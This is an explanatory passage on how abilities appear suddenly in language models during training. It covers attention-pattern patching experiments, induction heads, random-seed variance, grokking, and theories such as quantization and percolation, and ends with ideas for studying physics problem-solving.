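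The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure and the answer was a single token, so all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain this jump. But the team tested one example at a time, and different examples of the same task became solvable at different training steps. An average over many examples would probably rise more gradually.

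### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier model

The team then tested whether the attention patterns were responsible for the jump:

1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the example and the one just before it.
2. They ran the later checkpoint on the example and recorded every head's attention pattern.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same example, but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. They repeated this for each head and noted how much the probability of the right token rose.
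4. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all their patterns at once.

With the 16 attention patterns replaced, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance, so it already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. One of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token the model should copy. Replacing more patterns had a larger effect, so the ability didn't depend on a single head.

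Baherwani and colleagues got similar results when models had to complete a word from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or identify Mary as the person John was giving something to in a sentence about them both. In the last task, one attention head shifted most of its weight from "John" to "Mary".

The researchers changed the patterns and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they chose the 16 heads based on their effect on the same example, which makes a large result more likely. These tasks also mostly required finding the right part of the text, because the text already contained the answer or a close clue to it. A physics problem may require a long calculation even after the model has found the right equation.

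### Why some patterns are hard to learn

To control how hard a pattern was to find, the team trained new models on an artificial task they called a linear map. In a tiny version, the input is the four bits 1011. Each output bit is 0 if the sum of certain input bits is even and 1 if it is odd:

| Output bit | Input positions to add | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
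| Second | 2 and 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 and 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 and 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The model gets only the text 1011 0101, followed by many more examples that use the same hidden positions. If an attention head reads position 1 but not position 3, the first output bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss can't fall until the model has found both positions.

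The real task had 16 input bits, and each output bit required adding three of them. A one-layer model's loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply, with each drop coming when the model learned the input positions for one output bit. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. When the team artificially increased the attention to the correct positions, the model learned the whole task almost at once.

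Sparsity, the share of input bits that matter, had a large effect on difficulty. With 16 input bits, the task was hardest when about half of them mattered. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose three and one way to choose all 16, so the number of possible patterns probably explains some of the difficulty. It can't explain all of it, because there are only 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32, yet with 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

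Longer contexts can slow learning even when the pattern is simple. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models could learn this with short rows, but with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the team increased the attention to the correct cells, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps, regardless of row length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simplified model, where the time needed to learn one kind of attention pattern grew with the square of the context length.

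Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads helped on both of their artificial tasks. They suggest that each head learns separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will learn the pattern. However, each head also needs enough capacity for the task. When they divided a network of fixed width into 128 tiny heads, the network still learned the linear map but was slower on the task with rows of cells. Having more heads could help explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but those models also have more capacity elsewhere.

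### The same model trained ten times

Developers usually train a large model once, so they can't tell whether another seed would have given a different result. Suppose they trained two sizes of model ten times each and got these invented scores on a task:

| Model | Accuracy in ten runs, lowest to highest (%) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 88, 91, 94 | 29% | 3% |
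| Larger | 2, 2, 3, 3, 89, 90, 91, 92, 93, 95 | 56% | 89.5% |

Three of the smaller model's ten runs learned the task. The average score across all ten was 29%, but no run scored close to that. Six of the larger model's ten runs learned it. The chance of success only doubled, but the median score jumped from 3% to almost 90%. A developer who trained each size once would have a 42% chance of seeing the ability appear suddenly and a 12% chance of seeing it disappear.

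In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of split in real models. They trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed a successful group and an unsuccessful one. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss.

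The task also had a real minimum size, since models with only one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were. A task can therefore have two thresholds, one where success becomes possible and a higher one where most runs succeed. Training only one model at each size can easily miss the lower threshold.

Repeating a language model's full training many times would have taken too much compute, so the team randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions this way and trained each one further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some versions scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. All the versions of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher.

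That is weaker evidence about knowledge, because guessing among four options also scores 25%. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format.

Seeds may matter less for the simplest skills. Howe examined five Pythia models of three sizes and found that all of them learned to repeat random sequences by the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint came at about half that many tokens, so smaller differences in timing wouldn't have shown.

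### Induction heads

Language models repeat sequences using a mechanism that researchers understand unusually well. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together make token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

The first head, in an earlier layer, adds information about the preceding token to each token. The second, called the induction head, can then find B, the token that came after the previous A, and raise its probability. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

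When tested on the opening of a Harry Potter book, models that had just formed induction heads became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

The change came early, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and was large enough to show as a bump in the average loss. The team measured how much better models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

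One-layer models didn't improve in this way, because the second head needs the first one's output. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could use information about the previous token, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models also greatly reduced their ability to learn from context. For large models, most of the evidence was that induction heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

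*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that the heads doing this work can change during training. The study followed three larger models that use about one billion parameters for each token. Induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, and by then about two-thirds of the heads in the final group were already doing this job. But the heads in both the early and final groups made up only about a third of all the heads in either group. For example, if ten heads did the job early on and six did it at the end, with four in both groups, the early group would include two-thirds of the final one, but the shared heads would be only 4 of the 12 involved.

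Some of the early heads stopped contributing, while others took on a different part of the same task. A model can therefore keep an ability while the parts responsible for it change. A model can also lose some of an ability. In the smallest Pythia model Howe examined, the main induction head's score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

### How grokking differs from abrupt learning

In the linear map experiments, the training loss itself dropped suddenly, which researchers call abrupt learning. In grokking, a model gets its training examples right long before it suddenly starts to get new ones right.

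*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the original experiments. They used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Small networks memorised the training sums while still guessing on others. After many more passes over the same sums, they suddenly learned the general rule.

Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it first. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports a similar delay in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After the training loss had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the network became more structured, and the models moved from memorising to generalising. This happened at different times for different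 groups of training data. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studies delayed generalisation in grammar. These cases differ from the original one, where the model had already mastered its training examples, because a language model still makes many wrong predictions after its loss has levelled off.

### How many sudden changes can make a smooth curve

If models learn individual skills suddenly, their average loss could still fall smoothly because they learn different skills at different times. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this idea into a theory with three assumptions. Knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful units first. And the k-th most useful unit is needed with a frequency given by a power law:

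p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that each prediction depends on one unit, and that the average loss on such a prediction is b before the model learns the unit and a afterwards. After the model has learned n units, its average loss is:

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a unit the model hasn't learned. For a power law, this sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the part of the loss that training can still remove also falls as n^−α.

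With α = 1, for example, a model that has learned four units lacks the one it needs for 13.5% of predictions. This falls to 7.1% with eight units and 3.7% with 16. Each new unit causes a small jump, but the total loss falls smoothly. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in model size, as Kaplan and colleagues observed.

The team demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks similar to one row of the linear map. A network learned each task suddenly, but its average loss fell smoothly because the tasks appeared at very different frequencies.

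The evidence from language is less clear. For most of the Pythia models, loss fell with size at a rate of α = 0.083, which implies that the frequencies of the units should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The team estimated these frequencies by grouping tokens for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. They got an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The predicted value is within that range, but so are many others. They analysed only the smallest Pythia model this way.

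Some tokens became predictable suddenly at a particular model size, but predictions of most tokens improved over several sizes. The theory can explain this gradual improvement if predicting those tokens takes several units. However, Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the learning as gradual. They say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues.

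### Combining skills

Adapting a physics calculation takes several skills at once, whereas the quantization model treats skills as independent. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calculates how quickly a model should improve at such combinations. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes in understanding are closely related to the part of its loss that better predictions could remove. Under the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves that part of the loss.

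Suppose a model misunderstands at most 10% of texts that each need four skills, and a tenfold increase in scale lowers that limit to 5%. If we join the texts in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a text the larger model misunderstands, which is the same limit the smaller model had for single texts. Each pair needs eight skills, or four groups of two, so the mathematical guarantee that applied to single skills now applies to pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

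With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, too many for a model to have seen them all in training. If it can handle even a tenth of them, it must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

But the theory predicts gradual improvement, so it doesn't explain sudden jumps. It also assumes that loss falls, without explaining why. Arora and Goyal note that the theory can't predict how fast a model will improve within one kind of text, such as science. A forecast about specialist physics would require that kind of prediction.

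### When scattered facts connect

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model might suddenly generalise from scattered facts. For example, a model might read that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic, and that a lawyer can be stoic. The shared property links the lawyer to the man, so the model can infer that a lawyer can probably walk. When there are few such links, the facts form small separate groups. Once there are enough links, most of the facts join into one large group, a transition physicists call percolation, and many new inferences become possible at about the same time.

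With E things and K properties, the transition comes after about √(E × K) random links. For 100 things and 400 properties, that is 200 of the 40,000 possible links, or 0.5%. Four times as many properties would require twice as many links.

The team tested this with an invented language. Models learned its grammar first, then which things could appear with which verbs, and finally which descriptions fitted which things. Performance on several other tasks improved soon after the models learned the rules those tasks depended on. In the final stage, the models got 30% to 35% of descriptions right, while memorization alone could have got them to at most 20%. When the team increased the number of properties, this stage began later, in proportion to the square root of that number, as the theory predicts.

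The theory failed on another task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. There, the transition point scaled with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, and the team couldn't explain why.

These theories make different predictions, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others:

| Theory | Its distinctive prediction | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (Michaud and colleagues) | Models learn skills in order of how often the training text needs them | How one skill depends on another |
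| Skill combination (Arora and Goyal) | Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine equally well | Why any ability appears suddenly |
| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | The threshold moves with the square root of the number of things or properties | Why other tasks in the same language follow a different rule |

### Evidence from models of up to 13 billion parameters

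In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined two or more others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. This suggests that random seeds affect when a model learns a skill more than they affect the general order. The order was consistent only when the team used the same pass mark for every model, not when they compared each model with its own best score.

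Models mostly succeeded at combined tasks after they had succeeded at the parts, which might mean that they build complex skills from simpler ones. But the scoring could produce much the same order even if they don't, because an answer to a combined task counts only if every step is right.

More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues could predict how a model's score on a combined task would change over training by using tasks that produced similar activity inside the network. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The result links internal changes to a wider range of skills than the patching experiments did, but it doesn't show what causes them.

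### From copying a token to solving a physics problem

None of these experiments shows how a frontier model came to handle specialist physics. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. They explained how a model selects a single token, while a physics solution can run to thousands of tokens. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning after their main training, and that stage could change which abilities they use. Outside researchers can't examine the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, or retrain either model with a different random seed.

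Researchers could start with one small part of a physics problem. In the Los Alamos test on fusion physics, for example, models used a formula for the growth of ripples after the ripples had become too large for it. Researchers could find the first checkpoint that avoids this error and copy its attention patterns into the checkpoint before it. If the earlier checkpoint then avoided the error too, it had probably only been failing to attend to the right parts of the input. If it still made the error, it more likely lacked a fact or couldn't yet do a necessary calculation.
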